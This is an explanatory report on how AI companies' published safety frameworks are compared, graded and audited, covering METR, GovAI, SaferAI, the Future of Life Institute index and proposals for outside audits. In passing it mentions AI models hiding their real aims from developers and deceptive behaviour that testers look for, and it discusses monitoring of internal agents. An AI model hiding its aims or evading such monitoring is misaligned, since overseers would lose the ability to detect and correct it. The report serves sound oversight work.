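# Proposals for grading, auditing and verifying AI companies' safety frameworks

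## What safety frameworks are and what METR found in them

A safety framework is a public policy in which an AI company explains how it will keep catastrophic risks from its most advanced models at an acceptable level. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. The dangers these documents mention most often are help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research beyond people's ability to supervise it.

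Most frameworks rest on conditional promises, known in the field as if-then commitments. The company names a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability in a model, and a protection that must be in place once a model reaches it. In an example paraphrased from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, its developer will strengthen security, control how people use the model and monitor that use in real time. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Holden Karnofsky, who described the general pattern, argued that companies could prepare in this way without first agreeing on whether the danger was imminent.

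### Where the idea came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) listed five things a good policy should cover: the limits beyond which further development would be unsafe, the protections needed below those limits, the tests that give early warning, the response if a model passes a limit before the protections are ready, and a way for outsiders to check that all this happens.

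METR used biological weapons as an example. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols, its developer would need to ensure that no user could get such help and that nobody could steal the model's weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and a thief could run them without the company's restrictions. If the developer could not guarantee that users would be unable to get this help, it would have to withhold the model from everyone, including its own staff. A developer that could not rule out theft would have to secure the weights as well as it could and avoid developing further models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

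METR hoped the scheme would suit both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought the worry premature, since development would stop only where tests found something dangerous. It offered voluntary promises as practice for later regulation and did not expect them to be enough. It recognized that careful companies might slow down while careless ones raced ahead, so it suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue if it had exhausted other ways of stopping its rivals and told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

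Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's explanation. Anthropic (2023) credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels used by laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Higher levels required stricter protections, and the company acknowledged that the system implicitly required it to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

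The idea spread through the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by the UK and South Korea in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks that would say when severe risks become intolerable, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Seoul Summit*. They also promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In December 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed twelve published frameworks and six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its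 devices.

### Adequacy and compliance

An outsider can ask whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it (adequacy) and whether the company does follow it (compliance). A company may comply fully with a framework that is too weak, or publish a strong one and ignore it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies guidance under the AI Act, makes the same distinction by requiring signatories to periodically assess both "framework adequacy" and "framework adherence".

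It is hard to judge whether a safety framework is adequate because, as METR notes, there is no consensus on what counts as acceptable. The experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) could not agree on what companies should do when a model breaches a threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), many frameworks also do not explicitly connect a model's abilities to their potential real-world impact. This makes it difficult to work out how much harm a given threshold would prevent.

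Outsiders struggle to check compliance because test results, security arrangements and the minutes of release decisions are all held inside the company. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and reported a few lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. It may well have been right, but it had found the lapses, assessed them and chosen how to describe them itself, and someone with only the published policy could have done none of this.

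Companies may not follow their frameworks. Schuett argues that pausing development costs so much that companies have a strong incentive to comply only superficially, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites this argument in support of internal audits. Companies have also kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. In research cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, they did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. A California law, SB 53, now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

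### METR's nine elements

The simplest thing an outsider can do is read the frameworks side by side, as METR has done since August 2024. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) described what the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common. In the March 2025 edition, METR added nine companies and checked whether their policies had the same components. The December 2025 edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), covers the updated policies of the same twelve companies and presents passages from the EU Code and SB 53 alongside them.

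The method is to look for nine elements in each policy, quote the relevant passages and list the companies whose policies contain each element. METR gives no marks. It describes the work as descriptive and not as a set of recommendations, and allows that it may have overlooked something. (Scored assessments do exist, among them *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).)

| Element | What METR looked for | March 2025 (of 12) | December 2025 (of 12) |
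|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new protections | 9 | 9 |
| Model weight security | Measures to keep unauthorised people from getting the weights | 11 | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Safeguards against misuse, such as training a model to refuse and monitoring its output | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | A commitment to hold a model back if its safeguards are not ready | 8 | 9 |
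| Conditions for halting development | A commitment to stop building the model in that case | 7 | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Tests designed not to underestimate what a model can do | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Set points or intervals for testing | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of how the company carries out the policy | 10 | 12 |
| Policy updates | An intention to revise the policy, and a procedure for doing so | 12 | 12 |

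METR separates halting development from halting deployment because withholding a model from the public does not remove every danger. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and some faults, such as a model hiding its real aims from its developer, may be detectable only during training.

Elicitation matters because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will look harmless in a naive test. Testers therefore use versions that do not refuse, give the model tools, or train it further on the task. OpenAI's framework treats even a careful result as a lower bound on what the model might do when others use it. Only seven policies cover elicitation, which is a weakness because an if-then commitment has no effect if the company fails to notice that its condition has been met.

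Six companies have all nine elements in their frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and Nvidia five each, and Cohere four. The first three were bound to do well because METR took the list of elements from their policies.

### What the counts can and cannot tell

The counts are good evidence of which promises have become normal. Every company promises to apply safeguards when it deploys a model, to put someone in charge of the policy and to revise it. Promises to stop are less common, and a third of the companies don't promise to stop development.

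The counts do not show how strong each promise is. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promises that further capabilities development "must be paused" if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. Nvidia's document mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but does not specify when that would be. Both count equally towards the eight. Google DeepMind is in the same row because of a passage that gives examples of when a model's risk would be acceptable, and a reader has to infer that the company would otherwise stop.

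Security for model weights varies just as much. For a model that reaches its first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind recommends the second of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop most opportunistic professionals. The stricter of the standards Anthropic had defined at the time was meant to stop most attackers, including organised criminals and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods.

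Companies also define their thresholds in very different ways. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares the help a novice gets from a model with the tools available in 2021. Amazon compares that help with other publicly available research and tools, so its baseline rises as those tools improve. xAI will deploy a model if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry, which measures how reliably the model refuses rather than what it is able to do.

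Even deciding whether a framework contains an element is partly a matter of judgement. In December 2025 METR credited Cohere with deployment mitigations, Meta with evaluation timing, and Nvidia with both accountability and conditions for halting development, none of which it had found in March. METR's running list shows updates only for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, so METR most likely read the same three documents differently the second time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds predefined thresholds in all safety frameworks; METR finds them in nine of twelve. The Forum, an industry body, counts any threshold that triggers closer scrutiny of a model, while METR counts only levels of capability that would pose severe risk.

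This means a full row in the table is weak evidence of adequacy and no evidence of compliance. That is not a fault in METR's work, which set out to describe the texts.

### What has changed since December 2025

METR published the latest edition on 9 December 2025 and appears not to have issued another. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy quoted in that edition with version 3.0. Williams and Freund describe the changes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The new version dropped the commitment to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptable. It turned the stronger security standard, meant to resist theft by states, into a recommendation for the whole industry, and it removed radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations from the risks it covers. Anthropic also promised periodic risk reports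 and a public list of safety goals.

Anthropic's reason was the one METR had foreseen in 2023, that a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. A footnote in the old policy had contained an escape clause, so the promise METR counted was always conditional, though few readers seem to have taken it that way. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

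If METR repeated its count, it might well no longer include Anthropic among the companies that commit to halting development. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in April, says explicitly that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit it to pausing. Three more revisions followed, and the policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July.

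In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices meet Californian and European rules. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document, so anyone checking either company now has two documents to compare with its conduct.

On 30 November 2026, nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic did pause, at least in part. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development.

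## Grading the published frameworks

METR counted the promises in each framework without judging how good they were. Judging them requires a standard, and researchers have tried both a few broad criteria that experts apply at their discretion and a long checklist of specific practices.

### The GovAI rubric

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a way to grade the frameworks when only four companies had published one. The three GovAI researchers expected early frameworks to have serious gaps, which graders could point out much as peer reviewers do for scientific papers. They also hoped that companies would compete for good grades if the grades were public and people trusted them. Grading could give regulators practice, which they would need if they one day had to judge frameworks, and could help the public spot "safety washing", where a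 company makes its framework out to be better than it is. It might also help the industry work out what best practice is.

The rubric has three categories. Effectiveness is whether the framework is adequate, adherence is whether the company will follow it, and assurance is whether outsiders can be confident of both. The categories contain seven criteria, and graders judge each criterion using two to four indicators, 21 in all.

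Effectiveness covers credibility and robustness. For credibility, graders look for a clear explanation of how the thresholds, tests and safeguards would together keep risk acceptable. They also check whether evidence supports that explanation and, as a weaker sign, whether experts find it convincing. Robustness is how well the framework would still work if part of the explanation is wrong. A company can leave a safety margin by applying safeguards before a model reaches the threshold, or use several safeguards in case one fails. It can also test the framework against worst-case scenarios and keep revising it.

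Adherence covers feasibility, compliance and empowerment. A promise is feasible if the necessary science exists and the company has the skills, time and money to keep it. Compliance is how likely the company is to keep its promises, judged by whether it names the people responsible, gives them reasons to comply, monitors them and has someone else oversee the work. Empowerment is whether those people have the resources they need and enough autonomy, for example to resist pressure from the product team.

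Assurance covers transparency and external scrutiny. Transparency is how well outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them. For external scrutiny, graders check whether independent experts review the framework and whether third parties audit how the company carries it out.

Each criterion gets a grade from A to F. An A means that the framework fully satisfies the criterion, any further improvement would be marginal, and the effort clearly matches the stakes. A C means that it satisfies the core of the criterion but has notable room for improvement, and an F means that almost every part needs work. Alaga and colleagues illustrate the scheme with five invented frameworks. One gets an A for transparency, a B for external scrutiny and a D for credibility, so outsiders could understand it well but would have good reason to doubt that it would work.

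They suggest three ways to arrive at the grades:

- In a survey, independent experts, ideally more than twenty, each grade the framework, and the organisers average the results. This is the cheapest method, but a rigid questionnaire leaves little room for discussion.
- In a Delphi study, the experts also see anonymous summaries of each other's reasons, discuss them at a workshop and may then change their grades. The discussion can improve their judgement, or it can lead them to defer to the best-known person in the room.
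- In an audit, experts grade the framework with access to confidential information. This helps most with credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment, but it takes longer and depends on the company's cooperation.

Four of the seven criteria are therefore hard to grade well from the published text.

Alaga and colleagues acknowledge six limitations of their rubric. A company can learn from a poor grade what to improve, but not how. Many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, so graders may disagree. Few people have the expertise to grade frameworks. The list of criteria is probably incomplete. Neighbouring grades are hard to tell apart, especially in the middle of the scale. The rubric also does not weight the criteria, although they are unlikely to be equally important.

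Two years later, nobody appears to have applied the rubric to a real framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, lists it as proposed but not applied. Even Williams and Freund, at GovAI, gave no grades when they reviewed version 3 of Anthropic's policy. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because they thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive, partly because they thought it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it would not follow. A grader using the rubric might well have lowered the policy's mark for credibility and raised its mark for feasibility, since a company can make a framework easier to follow by promising less.

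### Combining the grades

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade. They point out that a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not deserve praise, but readers may still average the grades.

Grades can depend heavily on the method. For example, suppose two frameworks, X and Y, each have a score between 0 and 1 in every category.

| Framework | Effectiveness | Adherence | Assurance | Average | Product |
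|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.162 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.216 |

Framework X would do little to control risk, but its company follows it closely and outsiders can confirm this. X ranks above Y when the grader averages the scores, because its two high scores make up for the low one. Multiplying the scores puts Y ahead, because a low score then reduces the whole result.

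Multiplying makes good sense for effectiveness and adherence, because an ineffective framework remains ineffective however faithfully a company follows it. The case is weaker for assurance, because a company could keep risk low without giving outsiders any way to confirm it.

In a footnote, Alaga and colleagues suggest a possible formula for graders who want to penalise low scores and also give some categories more weight:

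(weight 1 × Effectiveness) × (weight 2 × Adherence) × (weight 3 × Assurance)

The formula penalises low scores, but the weights have no effect on the ranking. Rearranging it gives:

(weight 1 × weight 2 × weight 3) × (Effectiveness × Adherence × Assurance)

The first bracket is the same number for every framework. If effectiveness has a weight of 3 and the other two categories each have a weight of 1, X scores 0.486 and Y scores 0.648. Both scores have tripled, and Y's is still a third higher than X's.

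Exponents would change how much each score counts, which is what the weights are meant to do. If the grader squares the effectiveness score before multiplying, X falls to 0.032 and Y to 0.130, so Y's score is four times X's. If the grader takes its square root instead, which makes effectiveness matter less, X scores higher, with 0.362 to Y's 0.279. Any grader who publishes a single number has to choose how much each score counts, and that choice can decide who comes first.

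### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI did give each framework a single score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which it released in December 2025 and revised in March 2026, covers the same twelve companies that METR had compared. SaferAI used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (applying safeguards), and governance.

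SaferAI chose specific criteria because, in its view, broad ones such as robustness name an important property but don't specify which practices would satisfy it. One of its criteria, for example, is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological weapons. Alaga and colleagues had anticipated this objection and called the vagueness of their criteria partly deliberate, because it may be difficult to specify precisely what a good framework contains. They also warned that the ideal framework might look quite different from current best practice. It might, for instance, rule out training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe.

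SaferAI scores each criterion from 0% to 100%. A bare mention gets 10%, and a decent treatment with important gaps gets 50%. A company that says it "may" do something scores lower than one that says it "will". SaferAI published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree with its grading.

The overall score is a weighted average in which the four areas count equally, but the criteria within each area don't. The weights appear in a July 2025 edition of the scores from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Covering risks already described in the literature counted for 5% of the total, while having an adequate method for the company to search for unknown risks itself counted for about 2.5%. Someone more worried about unknown risks might reverse those weights.

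| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
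| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best practice of any peer | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The bottom row shows an imaginary company that adopts, for each criterion, the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks. It would score three times the median.

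The scores are so low because the frameworks lack several things the criteria require. No company sets a risk limit that combines the severity of a harm with its probability. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. No company sets a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. None commits to a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed.

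Boards, risk officers and internal auditors have done governance work in other industries for decades, and some AI companies already have good arrangements on paper. Even so, seven of the twelve frameworks score zero for internal audit. SaferAI suggests that companies may be able to improve governance by adopting existing practices, while adequate methods for risk analysis may not exist yet. If so, Alaga and colleagues' argument about vagueness is fairly strong for risk analysis but weak for governance, where it is already possible to say what a good framework should contain.

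### What the scores leave out

SaferAI scores whether a framework contains the right commitments but doesn't assess their quality. A company can score well for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an external audit even if it then chooses an auditor without the necessary expertise.

The scores are also based on companies' written commitments, regardless of whether they keep them. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the document reporting its test results, although its framework committed it to sharing them. Conversely, a company with good internal practices but a sparse framework will score badly. Sixteen of the 65 top scores went to companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the five that SaferAI regards as having the most capable models. Companies outside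 that group may find it easier to write ambitious frameworks because they face less pressure to act on them.

The benchmark comes from SaferAI's earlier work on how AI companies should manage risk, so a low score partly measures how far a company's approach differs from SaferAI's. SaferAI discloses that it also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. That score is poor evidence that an independent judge would rank G42 above Meta and Google DeepMind. It need not reflect favouritism, since an organisation that helps draft a framework will naturally include what it thinks a framework needs.

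Anthropic's 34% is out of date. It applies to version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, which still contained the promise to pause.

Small differences in the table mean little. Multiplying the four published area scores instead of averaging them would put OpenAI narrowly ahead of Anthropic, though rounding could account for that lead.

A company's grade can depend heavily on what evidence the grader considers. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, gives them 5% and 20%. SaferAI attributes the difference to scope, since it reads only the frameworks and other assessments also consider things such as safety research and reports on individual models. Meta scores about as well as Google DeepMind on the frameworks alone because its framework has more explicit commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release,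 while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines a checklist with expert discretion. The summer edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then assigned the grades, though not every expert graded every area.

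For safety frameworks, the experts worked with SaferAI's four areas and drew on its evidence, but they did all the scoring themselves and decided how much weight each area deserved. Their average grades were:

| Company | Safety frameworks | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
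| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Google DeepMind ranks above Meta here, the reverse of SaferAI's order, even though the experts used SaferAI's areas. So scope may not fully explain the earlier disagreement, and judgement probably matters too. The comparison is imperfect because some frameworks changed between the two assessments.

The experts graded more than the published text. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework but avoided an F, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. They scored only one step below xAI, which has a framework. Readers can check every score SaferAI gives, but the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much its experts disagreed.

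The experts' criticisms largely match SaferAI's. Thresholds are rarely quantitative, so it is unclear what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Few frameworks give anyone independent the power to stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the experts could not tell who at Google DeepMind has the authority to decide. The gaps are probably real, since two groups found them using different methods, but the agreement is weaker support than it seems because the groups relied on shared evidence.

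The experts' main new concern was that companies were weakening their commitments. The Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. One expert thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's framework still received the best grade because the experts found it the most detailed and gave it credit for provisions such as outside reviews.

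The institute is not neutral. The index's information-sharing area includes an indicator for whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". The institute's position is a reason for caution about the overall grades, but it matters less for the framework grades, which outside experts assigned using SaferAI's areas.

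### Whether grades improve frameworks

Alaga and colleagues hoped that public grades would set off a race to the top, but the results so far are discouraging. Of the eight companies also graded in the index's previous edition, from winter 2025, only Meta improved its overall grade. The grades of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek fell, and the other three did not change. Two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may explain part of the decline, and nobody knows what the companies would have done without grades.

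Individual frameworks have also become weaker while being graded. xAI revised its framework in August 2025, during SaferAI's assessment. The new version dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places, so SaferAI lowered xAI's scores. A poor grade may embarrass a company, but it does not oblige it to do anything, including cooperate with the graders. xAI answered the survey for the index's previous edition but did not respond to Future of Life Institute staff this time.

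## Letting outsiders review and audit the company

Outsiders can't tell from a published framework whether a company follows it. SaferAI noticed that the test report for Grok 4 was missing because xAI should have published it, but SaferAI could not have detected a skipped test or a poorly secured copy of the model weights.

Testing a finished model from outside does not close this gap. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that how a company runs and supervises a model often affects the risk as much as the model's behaviour does. For example, the risk depends partly on whether the company's monitoring covers every place it uses the model. Alaga and colleagues' rubric had already given credit for outside audits of how a company carries out its framework, and two later proposals describe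 how outsiders could do such work.

### Checking a company against its own framework

In a third-party compliance review, an independent outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, set out the choices a company would face when commissioning one. They expect a review to improve compliance as well as measure it, because employees tend to perform better when they anticipate an audit and sometimes tell reviewers things they have not told management. A credible review could also reassure rivals that the company is following its framework, and some rivals define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released.

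No existing profession has all the skills needed for these reviews. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to conduct compliance reviews and handle secrets, but have little experience of frontier AI. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models, but had never conducted a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote their paper. The paper's more demanding options therefore pair an accounting firm with AI specialists.

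Reviewers could draw on four kinds of information:

- Structural information describes how the company intends to govern itself. It includes organisation charts, board minutes and interviews with senior executives.
- Procedural information describes how the company puts those intentions into practice, for example in internal reports, process documents and approval emails.
- Operational information shows what staff do from day to day. Reviewers get it by interviewing them, sitting in on meetings and following a piece of work from start to finish.
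- Technical information comes from the models and the systems around them, and includes test results, logs and the reviewers' own tests.

A reviewer with only structural information could confirm that a committee must approve each release, but not that its members read the test results first.

The reviewer also needs something specific to check. Grading each promise as written is cheap, but many promises are too broad to test. The company can instead break a promise down into controls, which are arrangements that a reviewer can find to be present or absent. Homewood and colleagues give an invented example in which the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after the company releases the model. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.) The reviewer answers yes or no to whether the company has each of five controls:

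1. Two team members monitor the safety case.
2. The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents.
3. Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
4. The company reviews its threat model every quarter.
5. Staff meet to check the safety case after each release.

Suppose the company has everything except the quarterly review. A reviewer who checks all five controls will find the gap, and the company will know what to fix. However, Homewood and colleagues envisage reviewers testing a random selection of the controls for each objective. Testing two of the five gives a 40% chance of picking the missing one, and testing four gives an 80% chance. Even passing all five checks would not prove that the safety case is accurate, because the two monitors might overlook a new way of bypassing the model's safeguards.

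Some promises are worded so loosely that a company can hardly break them. Anthropic's framework, for example, said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. The company could comply with this without consulting anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest that frameworks state when consultation is required. A framework could require it whenever a test result comes within a stated margin of a capability threshold.

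A safety commitment can be precise but weak. xAI's limit on how many restricted questions a model may answer is easy to check, but a reviewer could truthfully report full compliance without learning how dangerous the model is. Homewood and colleagues leave the question of whether commitments are strong enough to a separate adequacy review. A company that faces only a compliance review has some reason to promise less.

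The company would decide in advance what happens if it fails a review. It could carry on as before, or delay certain steps, such as training or releasing a model, until it complies in key areas or in all areas. It could schedule reviews whenever it liked, at regular intervals, or around events such as a release. Staff may behave unusually well when they expect a review, which is a drawback of annual reviews but an advantage just before a release.

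Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages, which also differ in how much the company discloses afterwards.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation organisation | Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
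| Assessment | The framework as written | A light set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
| After a failure | No delay | Delay certain steps until a few key areas comply | Delay certain steps until a wider set of key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist package would give outsiders very little assurance. An accounting firm with limited knowledge of AI would compare board minutes with loosely worded promises, at a time that suited the company. A bad result would not delay anything, though the review may be useful as a rehearsal. Homewood and colleagues think that leading companies could manage either of the first two packages in a first review and do more later. The comprehensive package is much stronger, but the company would still choose the key areas and decide which findings to accept.

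### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader audits. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, and he and Homewood each contributed to both papers. In a frontier AI audit, outsiders with access to confidential information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices against regulations and industry best practice. A company could not pass merely by following a weak framework of its own. But there are no agreed detailed criteria for these audits yet, so auditors would face the same disagreements as the graders about what counts as adequate.

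The audit would cover the misuse of AI systems, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It would also look at the company as a whole, because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company's overall risk. A public chatbot may be well protected while an internal model has fewer safeguards and wider permissions. A company may also change a filter or connect a new tool the week after an audit, or secure its public service well but leave the model weights exposed. Auditors would therefore examine governance and computing hardware too, partly because unexplained chip use could point to an undisclosed training run.

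An audit's result deserves less trust the more the auditor had to accept without checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit.

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks testing one system, with some internal information | Most of what the company says, including that its practice matches its documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
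| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with deeper access to models, internal documents and staff, repeating some of the company's tests | That the areas sampled are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
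| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records | That nobody is using evasion techniques or cryptographic weaknesses unknown to experts | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that, in three weeks, they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor could confirm that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model, and would probably notice if it had published only its most flattering test results. Neither level can reliably detect fraud. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, and AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough for rival states to rely on when verifying an agreement.

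Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, and expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were not yet feasible. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though they call both dates uncertain.

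They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The AI body would set standards subject to government approval, inspect the quality of audits and revoke the accreditation of bad auditors.

Homewood and colleagues, by contrast, wrote for a company that wants to commission a review voluntarily. The company would choose the reviewer and the terms, and the reviewer would hold it only to its own promises. An accounting firm would lead the review in their packages, whereas Brundage and colleagues require deep expertise in AI and would let a lead auditor bring in other firms. The plan from Brundage and colleagues answers more of the public's questions, but it depends on standards, institutions and trained people that do not yet exist. Some of Brundage's coauthors also have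 an interest in the plan, because they work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all expect work as auditors.

### The first inspections

When Homewood and colleagues wrote their paper, Anthropic and G42 had both promised to commission compliance reviews. It is unclear whether either company has done so. The best-documented inspections since then have taken other forms.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment, run from 16 February to 16 March 2026, of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to confidential information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which confidential facts METR could disclose,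 and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements.

Each company could also withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its confidential information. This made it safer to take part, but readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. Companies could redact or anonymise confidential details, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

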